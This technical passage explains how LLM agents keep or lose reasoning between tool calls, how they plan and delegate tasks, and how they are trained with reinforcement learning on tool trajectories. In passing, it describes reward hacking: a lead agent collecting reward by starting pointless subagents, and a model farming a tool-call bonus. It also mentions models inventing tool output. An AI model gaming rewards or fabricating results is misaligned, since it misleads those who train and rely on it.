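| When the system removes reasoning | Example | What the model has to rebuild |
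|---|---|---|
| At the next message, including a tool result | DeepSeek-R1 | Its plan, at every call |
| At the user's next message | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The reasons behind earlier choices, after each user message |
| Not when the user sends a message | GPT-5.6 by default, Kimi K3 | Nothing, until the context fills up |

When a company hides the raw reasoning, the harness often belongs to a customer and stores the history itself, so it has to send back reasoning that the customer is not allowed to see. The company's server therefore encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the tool call. The harness stores the encrypted copy and sends it back with the tool result, and the server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning into the model's context. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a version of this. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) adds the risk of hallucinations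 and harmful content to OpenAI's earlier reasons for hiding the raw text.

The rules in the table determine how long the model can use its reasoning. A company can combine any of the three with encryption, which determines who can read the reasoning. The person running the agent sees at most a summary, and Anthropic has a different model write it. The full reasoning still takes up space in the context.

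Encrypted reasoning is also easy to lose. OpenAI removes it when a customer switches to another model family or a less capable model, partly to stop others from training models on it. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also removes reasoning if the harness has edited anything before it, such as an old tool result. A harness that rewrites a long search result to save space can therefore lose the plan the agent made after reading it. Albert warns that if a harness leaves out Claude's reasoning, the system accepts the request without an error and the model continues without it.

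### What keeping it costs

Reasoning that stays in the context has to be processed again in every later cycle. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls and writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each one. By the last call, its context contains 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The model has read the first block again 19 times, the second 18 times and so on, for a total of

500 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 500 × 190 = 95,000 tokens.

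If the harness discards the reasoning and the model writes all of it again before each call, it writes the same 95,000 extra tokens. The model would probably rewrite only part of its reasoning, but writing takes much longer than reading because each new token needs its own pass through the network.

Caching makes input tokens even cheaper. A provider can store its calculations for the beginning of a context and reuse them in the next request, as long as that beginning has not changed. For o4-mini, OpenAI charged 75% less for cached input tokens. Removing a block of reasoning changes the context from that point on, so the provider must reprocess everything after it. OpenAI measured a rise in cache use from 40% to 80% when developers moved from its older interface, Chat Completions, to the Responses API, which can keep reasoning between calls. Coffey and Mital later described the gain as "40–80%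 better cache utilization", which is a different claim because a rise from 40% to 80% is a doubling.

Keeping all the reasoning is practical only for tasks up to a certain length, because the context window is a harder limit than price. A model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem, and OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. DeepSeek-V3.2 can read at most 128,000 tokens. It often checked its own work more than necessary, and its trajectories exceeded this limit on some tool-use tests and in more than 20% of its web-search test cases. On BrowseComp, one of the web-search tests, it scored 51.4% without shortening the context and 67.6% with a method for doing so.

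### Measured effects

The most detailed comparison comes from MiniMax (2025), the Chinese developer of MiniMax-M2. It ran the model on five benchmarks with and without the reasoning from earlier rounds.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
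| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The pattern makes sense given what each benchmark requires. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes bugs in real software, and the edited files and test results already record much of its progress. In τ²-bench, it serves a simulated customer over a long conversation and must remember what it has decided. In BrowseComp, it searches for hard-to-find facts, so it helps to know which leads it has already ruled out.

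The exact sizes are less certain, partly because MiniMax gives no margins of error or number of runs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists MiniMax-M2 at 76.9 on τ²-bench, averaged over the benchmark's categories, so the score of 87 probably comes from a different selection of tasks or a different set-up. MiniMax built M2 around interleaved thinking and tells users to keep the full history. Removing earlier reasoning may therefore hurt M2 partly because that situation was rare in its training. A model trained to work without its earlier reasoning might lose less.

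OpenAI's figures are smaller. Shortly after releasing o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that passing the reasoning back improved SWE-bench results by about 3% with the same prompt and set-up. M2's relative gain on SWE-bench Verified was similar, at 3.3%. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, when the Responses API preserved its reasoning. Neither OpenAI's 3% nor the GPT-5 figure is accompanied by the underlying scores. All of these numbers, including MiniMax's, come from developers trying to persuade customers to keep the reasoning or adopt a new interface. All of them are gains, but they are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

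Many users were probably running M2 in the lower-scoring way without knowing it. MiniMax published its comparison because it had seen customers' software drop M2's reasoning between rounds. The widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send the reasoning back. Anthropic's interface allowed this, but many applications built on it still left the reasoning out.

A fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, later showed how losing earlier reasoning affects everyday use. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. Resuming a long session after a break took a lot of computation because the cache had expired. InfoQ (2026) describes an extreme case in which a user with 900,000 tokens in the context came back after an hour, and the next message used up a significant part of the user's allowance. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic introduced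 a change meant to clear old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

Because of a bug, the software cleared the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current job disappeared. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes complaints that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Clearing the reasoning was meant to save computation, but the bug probably increased it. Users' usage allowances ran out faster, which Anthropic attributes to cache misses caused by the constantly changing context.

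These complaints are not a controlled measurement, and some may have had a different cause. Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning for the same two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, from 4 March to 7 April. But the symptoms are what one would expect from an agent that can see its past actions and not the reasons for them. The fault was hard to notice because the agent kept working, and it got past code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

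## How a task is divided into steps

In the rebooking example, the agent used step-by-step planning, choosing each call only after it had read the previous result. In whole-plan planning, an agent writes out all the steps before taking any of them. Many systems fall in between. The form of a plan determines how often the model runs, which steps can run at the same time, and how much the agent can still change when a result is disappointing.

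### Lists

A ReAct agent plans only its next action and rereads its history before each one. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, worked out the cost. Suppose the instructions, examples and question take up F tokens, and each step adds s tokens of thought, call and result. Over k steps the model reads about

kF + s × k(k − 1)/2 tokens.

ReWOO replaces the loop with an ordered list of steps. A language model called the planner writes all the steps at once, using placeholders such as #E1 for results it does not have yet. Workers then run the tools and fill in the placeholders. Finally, a solver, also a language model, reads the plan with its results and writes the answer. The models read the fixed text at most twice and each step once, or about 2F + ks tokens for k steps. With 1,000 tokens of fixed text (F) and 300 tokens per step (s), a five-step task takes 8,000 tokens with ReAct and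 at most 3,500 with ReWOO. A 20-step task takes 77,000 with ReAct and at most 8,000 with ReWOO.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public question sets, using GPT-3.5. ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens on average and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. On HotpotQA, it scored 42.4% to ReAct's 40.8% with a fifth of the tokens. The higher accuracy is surprising because ReWOO's planner wrote the steps without access to any results.

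Among 100 failures of each method, faulty reasoning played a part in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. A useless search result often led ReAct to repeat the same calls in a loop, and 18 of its failures hit the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, while none of ReWOO's did. More of ReWOO's failures involved searches that found nothing useful (29 against 20) and solvers that missed an answer contained in their input (11 against 3).

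Much of ReWOO's advantage over ReAct depended on the limits of 2023 models. Context windows are now far longer, and caching has greatly reduced the computation needed to reread earlier text. The test questions also required little planning. On three of the six datasets, GPT-3.5 without tools did better than both methods.

A fixed list works badly when the agent does not know its surroundings. Xu and colleagues give the example of a household game in which the agent must put a vase in a safe, in a room with dozens of drawers, shelves and cabinets. The planner would have to list a search of every one. A list can also rest on a wrong guess about a result. In one type of failure, ReWOO planned to look a person up on Wikipedia and then extract the person's age, but the retrieved text did not give an age. A fixed list does help with security, because instructions hidden in a search result cannot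 add steps to it.

Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI use a looser task list. The model writes down a few tasks, marks each one when it is done, and adds or drops tasks as it learns more about the code. The list records the remaining tasks, but the agent still chooses each tool call as it goes.

### The trip as a graph

A list puts all steps in a single order, even when some are independent of each other. A dependency graph has an arrow from one step to another only if the second must wait for the first. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, built LLMCompiler, which plans with such a graph. Its planner writes tasks with placeholders, much as ReWOO's does. Ordinary software then sends out each task as soon as all its placeholders have values, so independent tasks run in parallel. If the results make new steps necessary, the system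 sends the results back to the planner, which writes a new graph.

For the trip, the plan could look like this, with an assumed running time for each tool:

```
$1 = get_booking()                 1 s
$2 = search_flights($1)            4 s
$3 = search_hotels($1)             3 s
$4 = compare_prices($1, $2, $3)    1 s
$5 = change_flight($4)             2 s
$6 = change_hotel($4)              2 s
```

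Each search covers all the possible days. One after another, the six steps take 1 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 13 seconds. In the graph, a step can start once the slowest of the steps it depends on has finished. If d(v) is the duration of step v, its earliest finishing time is

F(v) = d(v) + max F(u),

where the maximum covers every step u that v depends on. The booking arrives after 1 second, the hotels after 4, the flights after 5 and the comparison after 6. Both changes finish after 8 seconds. That is the length of the longest dependent path, 1 + 4 + 1 + 2, and no amount of parallel work can shorten it. A faster hotel search would not help either, because the comparison would still have to wait for the flights.

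These times don't include the model's reasoning. If an agent reasons for 5 seconds before each of the six calls, it adds 30 seconds, so writing the whole graph at once may save more time than running steps in parallel. Kim, Moon and colleagues measured both effects together. LLMCompiler was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct on HotpotQA and 3.7 times as fast on film recommendations, where the searches are independent. On a new benchmark with more complicated dependencies, it was up to 2.3 times as fast.

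Two of the five seconds saved on the trip come from making both changes at once, which is unwise. Neither change needs the other's result, so the graph has no arrow between them, and LLMCompiler would send out both as soon as the comparison finished. Suppose the flight change fails 2% of the time and the hotel change 10% of the time, independently of each other. If the agent makes them together, the traveller ends up with a flight and a room in different weeks whenever exactly one fails:

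0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.6%.

If the agent changes the hotel first and continues only if that works, the mismatch occurs only when the flight change then fails, with a probability of 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%. Changing the flight first gives 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8%. With these numbers, the agent should start with the change that is more likely to fail. The whole task then takes 10 seconds instead of 8. If the room were non-refundable and the airline allowed free cancellation for a day, starting with the flight might be better. In either case, the planner has to add the arrow itself, because the order depends on the risk of failure, not on a missing piece of data.

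### Programs

The graph also has no branch for the case in which no pair of dates fits the budget. LLMCompiler would have to return to its planner to deal with this, but a program can simply include the condition. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed CodeAct, in which each of the agent's actions is a piece of Python code. The code can store results in variables, repeat a call in a loop and choose what to do next with an if-statement. For the trip, the agent might write:

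```
trip = get_booking()
offers = []
for day in ["2026-12-14", "2026-12-15", "2026-12-16"]:
    flights = search_flights(day)
    rooms = search_hotels(day, nights=3)
    offers.append(compare_prices(trip, flights, rooms))
best = min(offers, key=lambda offer: offer.extra_cost)
print(best if best.extra_cost <= 300 else "Nothing within budget")
```

This single action makes ten tool calls and stops before the two changes. The model reads nothing while the program runs, so it cannot catch a problem the code does not test for, such as a room on the wrong side of the city. The program prints the best offer so the model can check it before the agent spends any money.

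Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. Each model had to write its actions as Python, as plain text in a fixed format, or as JSON, the structured format used for most tool calls. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python and 53.7% with text. It needed an average of 5.5 turns with Python and 7.7 with text.

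Most of the gain from writing programs probably came from combining calls rather than from familiarity with Python. When each task needed only one call, the three formats were much closer for the strongest models. The test favoured programs in one respect, since it stopped every attempt after ten turns and a program can fit more work into a turn. The weaker models gained little, and most of the models with downloadable weights solved fewer than 6% of the tasks in any format.

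### Splitting only what proves too hard

For all of these plans, the planner must decide how detailed to make the steps. "Find a mug" may take one action if the mug is on the table, or twenty if it is in a cupboard, and the planner cannot know which in advance. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) postpones the decision until the agent has tried the step.

1. An executor, a ReAct-style agent, attempts the whole task.
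2. If it reports failure, a planner splits the task into a few smaller ones, usually three to five.
3. The planner joins them with AND if all must succeed in order, or with OR if any one is enough.
4. The system treats each smaller task in the same way, down to a maximum depth.

To put a clean mug on a desk, for example, the agent must find a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk. If the agent fails to find a mug, the planner can split that step into looking on the countertop OR looking in the cabinet, without splitting the other two steps.

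Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on the household game ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and TextCraft, a new game about crafting items from recipes.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| ReAct with repeated attempts | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Fixed plan, then execution | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

ADaPT calls its executor several times, but giving the executor extra attempts at the whole task helped little or not at all, so splitting the task seems to have mattered. The method relies on the executor to judge its own success, although Prasad and colleagues found that these judgements closely matched the games' scores.

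ADaPT identifies a step as too hard only after the executor tries it and fails. This is harmless in a text game, but an executor that attempted the entire trip might buy the Monday ticket before it reported failure. For such a task, the agent should use the method only for the searches and the comparison, and should not make either of the two changes as part of a trial run.

### How the tools shape the division

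A step is useful only if the agent can carry it out, so the best way to divide a task depends on the agent's tools, even when the request and the goal stay the same. If the traveller's agent had a tool that changed either both the flight and the hotel or neither, the two risky steps would become one safe step. If it had a tool that could hold a room for ten minutes, a good plan would be to hold the room, change the flight and then confirm the room.

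The agent therefore has to know its tools before it can divide the task well, which is hard when there are hundreds. Accuracy generally fell even when Xu and colleagues raised the number of tools on HotpotQA only from two to seven. They examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but missed with seven, and found that it had used the wrong tool in 17. In one case it searched for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses.

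One common remedy is to have a model pick a small set of relevant tools before the task starts, but a tool missing from that set is unavailable for the whole task. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proposes arranging the tools in a hierarchy that the agent explores as it plans. To build the hierarchy for AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications with 457 tools, the coding agent Codex sorted the tools into 137 categories using only their documentation. A program checked that each tool appeared exactly once.

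The agent starts at the top of the hierarchy and reads short summaries of the categories. It opens a category only if the task seems to need it, and once it knows enough about the available operations, it splits the task into stages that match them. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a request to read a project deadline in an email and add it to Todoist, a to-do application. The agent finds the email and task categories, divides the request into two stages, and passes the deadline from the first to the second. It reads a tool's exact description, including its required arguments, only when a stage is ready to run. If a stage is still too complex, the agent explores further and splits it again.

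The experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld's hardest tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per task. The tasks come in groups of similar variants, and the last column gives the share of groups in which the agent completed every variant.

| Method | How the agent learns about tools | Tasks completed | Groups completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve (a complete plan, then execution) | Fixed selection | 29.3% | 16% |
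| ADaPT | Fixed selection | 46.7% | 22% |
| ReAct | Fixed selection | 51.3% | 26% |
| TaReD's splitting | Fixed selection | 51.3% | 32% |
| TaReD's splitting | Short descriptions of all 457 tools | 52.0% | 22% |
| TaReD's splitting | Selection that can grow during the task | 58.7% | 42% |
| Full TaReD | Hierarchy | 69.3% | 48% |

Mao and colleagues' headline gain of up to 40 percentage points is over Plan-and-Solve, the weakest method; the gain over ReAct is 18 points. With the same fixed selection of tools, an agent using TaReD's task splitting completed exactly as many tasks as ReAct, so splitting increased the number of completed tasks only when the agent could also look for more tools.

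Missing tools explain part of the difference. In 12% of the tasks, Mao and colleagues found strong evidence that the fixed selection lacked a tool the agent needed. Even if the agent had completed all of those tasks, its score would have risen only to about 63%. The remaining gap suggests that the categories also help the agent divide the task, as Mao and colleagues argue. This evidence is less firm, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 150 tasks, on which the hierarchy's lead over the growing selection would be 16 tasks, and some of that lead could be luck.

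The full system showed the model information about only 7.4% of the tools on average, or about 34, and the exact descriptions of about 11. This saves context, but exploring the hierarchy can take extra model calls and more time.

### Handing steps to other agents

An agent can also give a step to another agent. The lead agent writes a description of the subtask, and the harness starts a subagent with its own context and its own loop of reasoning and tool calls. When the subagent finishes, the lead agent receives only its report. Delegation keeps pages of search results out of the lead agent's context and lets several subagents work at the same time. The disadvantage is that a subagent starts with only the information the lead agent has given it.

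In the trip example, this can go wrong if the lead agent asks one subagent for the cheapest flight and another for the cheapest room. The flight subagent recommends Monday, at $90 extra, and the hotel subagent recommends a stay from Tuesday, at $110 extra. Both results meet the requests and the total is well under $300, but the dates do not match. The lead agent should have asked both subagents for prices on every day, but it could do that only if it had already recognized that the two choices depend on each other.

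Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent studies the question, writes a plan and starts subagents, typically three to five, to search the web in parallel. The lead agent then reads their reports and decides whether to start more. It saves its plan outside its context because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. A final agent adds the citations.

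In an internal Anthropic test in 2025, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

Early versions of Anthropic's system delegated badly, and some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without further detail, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then instructed the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. It also added rules of thumb for effort: one agent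 with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

Part of the gain came from using more tokens. According to Anthropic, agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, and teams of agents use about 15 times as many as chats, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. A single agent allowed more tokens might therefore have closed some of the gap, until its context was full.

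Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving teams and single agents the same total budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using either a single agent or one of four types of team. The table shows average success rates on five of the benchmarks for a single agent and two of the team types.

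| Benchmark | One agent | Lead agent with subagents | Agents that debate as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

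In the financial tasks, one subagent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, and the lead agent could combine their findings. In PlanCraft tasks, each step changes the situation for the next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting. Only the third did necessary work, and the messages between them used up the budget. On PlanCraft, all four kinds of team performed worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms.

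Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding others tends to hurt. The evidence for a sharp threshold is thin. The effect from which they calculated it is only a tendency under their strictest statistical test, and the debating team on WorkBench improved on a single agent that already succeeded well over 45% of the time. The models date from 2025, and the average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt is very small by current standards. The finding about sequential tasks has a clearer explanation, which is that extra agents cannot shorten a chain of dependent steps, so it is more likely to last.

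The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic's test used questions that divide easily and let the team of agents use more compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues held compute constant, and teams then did much better only on the financial tasks.

### Learning to delegate

Anthropic improved its lead agent mainly by rewriting the agent's instructions. Developers can also train a model to divide tasks, as D-CORE does with a single model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train a lead agent for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, while keeping the subagents' weights fixed.

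According to Kimi's announcement of K2.5, a common failure in such training is that the lead agent simply does everything itself. Moonshot therefore added two temporary rewards to the usual one for the final result:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_parallel rewards the lead agent for starting subagents, and r_perf rewards it for solving the task. With only these two, the lead agent could collect reward by starting many subagents with pointless tasks, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

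Moonshot also measured the length of a run by its critical steps, which correspond to the longest path in the trip's graph. At each stage, the measure adds the lead agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the lead agent takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 32 critical steps, although the agents took 54 in all. Splitting the 30-step job in half would lower the count to 17, but splitting the 10-step job would not reduce it.

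K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and Moonshot reports that this makes wide searches up to 4.5 times as fast as with a single agent. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives higher limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6, but the same maximum speed-up.

The lead agent cannot easily learn which subagents were worth starting. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that when the lead agent starts a subagent, the run contains no record of what would have happened without that subagent.

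Running more subagents at once does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as lead agents and measures both the average number of subagents running at once and the time saved compared with running them in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Waiting for slow subagents and repeating work can cancel out the benefit of adding more. In web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that token use per agent is lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each additional agent raises both total token use and the average per agent.

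## Training on whole sequences of tool calls

Moonshot trained its lead agent with reinforcement learning on complete runs, and developers can train a single agent the same way. The basic method is the one DeepSeek used for R1, in which the model attempts each task several times and a program scores the attempts. Tools add three difficulties. Part of each attempt is text the model did not write, one score may have to cover dozens of actions, and someone has to build the agent's environment.

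### The learning problem

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, set out the problem for a model that can run Python code. At turn τ, the state is

s_τ = (x, H_τ, E_τ),

where x is the task, H_τ is the history so far and E_τ is the state of the environment. For the traveller's agent, x is the request to move the trip, H_τ holds the agent's reasoning, calls and results, and E_τ includes the actual bookings, fares and free rooms. The model can read x and H_τ, but it learns about E_τ only through its tools.

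The model then takes an action a_τ, which is either a piece of reasoning or a tool call. A call returns an observation o_τ, such as a list of fares, and may change the environment. The next state is

s_τ₊₁ = (x, H_τ ⊕ a_τ ⊕ o_τ, E_τ₊₁),

where ⊕ means adding text to the end. The run stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on turns. A verifier then gives the whole trajectory one reward. For the trip, this could be 1 if the traveller ends up with a flight and a room on matching dates for at most $300 extra, and 0 otherwise.

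Imitating good trajectories would be simpler than reinforcement learning, but few such trajectories exist. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pipelines* that a research report takes many rounds of searching and reasoning before the writing starts, and that paying people to record all of it is usually too expensive. Reinforcement learning needs only the task and a way to score the result. Many developers still begin by imitating some trajectories that another model wrote.

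The training program has to treat the tools' text differently from the model's own. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factors: the probability that the model takes each action, and the probability that the environment returns each observation. Only the first kind depends on the model's weights. When the program works out how to change the weights, the factors for the observations drop out:

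change in weights ∝ A × Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | everything before yₜ), summed over the tokens the model wrote.

Here A is the advantage of the attempt, π is the model's probability for a token, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. In practice, the program multiplies the training loss by zero at every token from a tool. The model still reads those tokens, but training does not make it more likely to write them.

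Tool text could dominate the training if it isn't excluded from the loss. If an agent writes 200 tokens for each call and gets back 2,000, about 91% of the tokens come from tools. Rewarding the whole text of a successful attempt would mostly teach the model to write fare lists and web pages itself, which is close to teaching it to invent results.

Tool text can disrupt training even when the program excludes it from the loss. The model would rarely have written such text itself, so a tool result can put the model in an unfamiliar context, where it is more likely to generate very improbable tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that this made training fragile. Their runs collapsed when they used each batch of attempts for four successive updates, which meant the later updates relied on attempts from an outdated version of the model. Training became stable when they generated new attempts for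 every update.

### Which of fifty calls mattered

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a correct answer may depend on one critical call. The final reward does not identify that call, and, as in R1's training, the same advantage applies to the whole attempt. If the traveller's agent repeats a useless search six times and then books the right trip, training makes those searches more probable too. Training also makes a perfect plan less probable if the last room sells just before the agent books it.

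Accidental credit and blame cancel out over many attempts, but this can take a long time. Suppose a task contains 50 choices between two options, the agent picks each option half the time, and it succeeds in half of its attempts. A success then has an advantage of +1 and a failure −1. Suppose one choice matters slightly, with the better option leading to success 55% of the time and the worse one 45%. The better option gets an average advantage of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. In a group of 16 attempts, about eight include any given option, and luck alone moves the average of eight results by about 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. The real effect is therefore too small to distinguish from the accidental effects of the other 49 choices. It takes about 800 attempts, or 400 per option, to reduce the variation from luck to 1/√400 = 0.05, half the size of the real effect.

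A reward for each step gives more precise feedback. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-CORE*, score calls against a reference solution:

R = R_format + R_struct + R_key + R_value

The four terms reward the required format, the right tool names, the right parameter names and the right values. An agent that called change_flight with only the date wrong would lose just part of the last term, whereas an outcome reward would give the whole trip 0. However, someone has to supply the reference calls, and a different but equally good solution can lose points. For example, an agent that runs three separate room searches does not match a reference that covers the three days in one search.

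Cheng and colleagues reward only the final answer. They decided against a bonus for calling the tool because the size of the bonus is hard to set and a model could collect it with pointless calls. They chose problems so hard that reasoning in text alone often fails, which gives the model an incentive to use the tool. An outcome reward can also change the reasoning before a call. In two of three training runs in *PRIOR* (2026), the reasoning before each of the first three calls grew longer, although it is uncertain whether the extra reasoning caused the successes. Cheng and colleagues' recipe and D-CORE use different models, tools and tasks, so comparing their results cannot show which kind of reward is better.

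### Building tasks and environments

A training task for an agent needs working tools, a request that requires them and a way to check the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how DeepSeek produced about 85,000 such tasks.

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Generated by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
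| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Synthetic | Generated by models |

For the search tasks, one agent explored an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question and answer about it. Several other agents then tried to answer the question, and another agent checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the original answer was right and every other answer was demonstrably wrong, which ensured that the questions were hard.

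The software tasks came from GitHub, where programmers report bugs and submit fixes. An agent installed each project so its tests could run. DeepSeek accepted the installation only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

The general tasks required entire artificial environments, which an agent built in four steps.

1. It took a category, such as trip planning, collected data from the web and stored them in a database.
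2. It wrote a set of tools for that database, each as a small program.
3. It wrote a simple task, a program that solves it and a program that verifies solutions. The solving program could get data only through the tools, and the agent revised both programs until the verifier accepted the solution.
4. It made the task harder in stages, updating both programs and adding tools when necessary.

One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Other limits apply to cheaper hotels. Finding such a trip means searching a huge number of combinations, but a program can check a proposed trip with a few comparisons.

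DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter removes impossible tasks but not tasks whose verifier accepts wrong answers. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50, the earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 12% on the first attempt, and GPT-5, the best model tested, solved 62%.

Training in artificial environments is useful only if the skill carries over to other tools. To test this, DeepSeek took a version of the model from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general tasks, with reasoning switched off. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench and on two tests with real software services, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark. Reinforcement learning on search and code alone did not improve these scores. This is good evidence that varied environments matter, although DeepSeek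 shows the gains only as curves and did not repeat the experiment with reasoning on.

The finished model trained on all four types of task. The table shows its December 2025 results on tools and environments that were not part of its reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | V3.2 without reasoning | V3.2 with reasoning | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 77.2% | 80.3% | 74.3% | 85.4% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
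| MCP-Universe | 38.6% | 45.9% | 35.6% | 50.7% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5% | 38.0% | 20.4% | 50.9% (GPT-5) |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6% | 35.2% | 17.6% | 38.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Reasoning raised scores on all four tests by 3 to 12 percentage points, but it added only one point on SWE-bench Verified (73.1% against 72.1%). DeepSeek ran the two MCP tests in its own environment, so those scores may not match results published elsewhere.

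### Adding a tool to a model that already reasons

A strong reasoning model may not use a tool it is given. Cheng and colleagues offered Python to two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on the difficult mathematics problems of BeyondAIME. The models almost never used Python, but their accuracy still fell, from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger one.

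The recipe that fixed this starts by training a smaller model to imitate a teacher, and the choice of teacher mattered. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 were about equally accurate, but GPT-OSS wrote many short pieces of code that built on each other, while MiniMax wrote long, self-contained programs. After learning from GPT-OSS, the smaller model made 29.3 calls per problem and wrote about 37,000 tokens. After learning from MiniMax, it made 1.2 calls, wrote about 68,000 tokens and was less accurate. Choosing problems on which the teacher did much better with Python than without it also raised accuracy on HMMT, a student mathematics competition, from 69.6% to 75.0%.

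Training only on examples with tools made the 4-billion-parameter model worse at reasoning without them. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME without Python dropped from 54.3% to 34.1%. It wrote programs anyway, made up their output and often ran out of space before it reached an answer. Mixing in examples of reasoning without tools raised accuracy to 49.0%.

Cheng and colleagues then tested when to switch from imitation to reinforcement learning, trying 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. After one pass, the 30-billion-parameter model called Python often but badly, and reinforcement learning strengthened these bad habits until training collapsed. After 16 passes, the model scored higher than after eight, but reinforcement learning collapsed again, apparently because the model had begun to copy accidental features of the teacher's text. Only the run that started after eight passes succeeded, so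 the highest score before reinforcement learning did not identify the best starting point.

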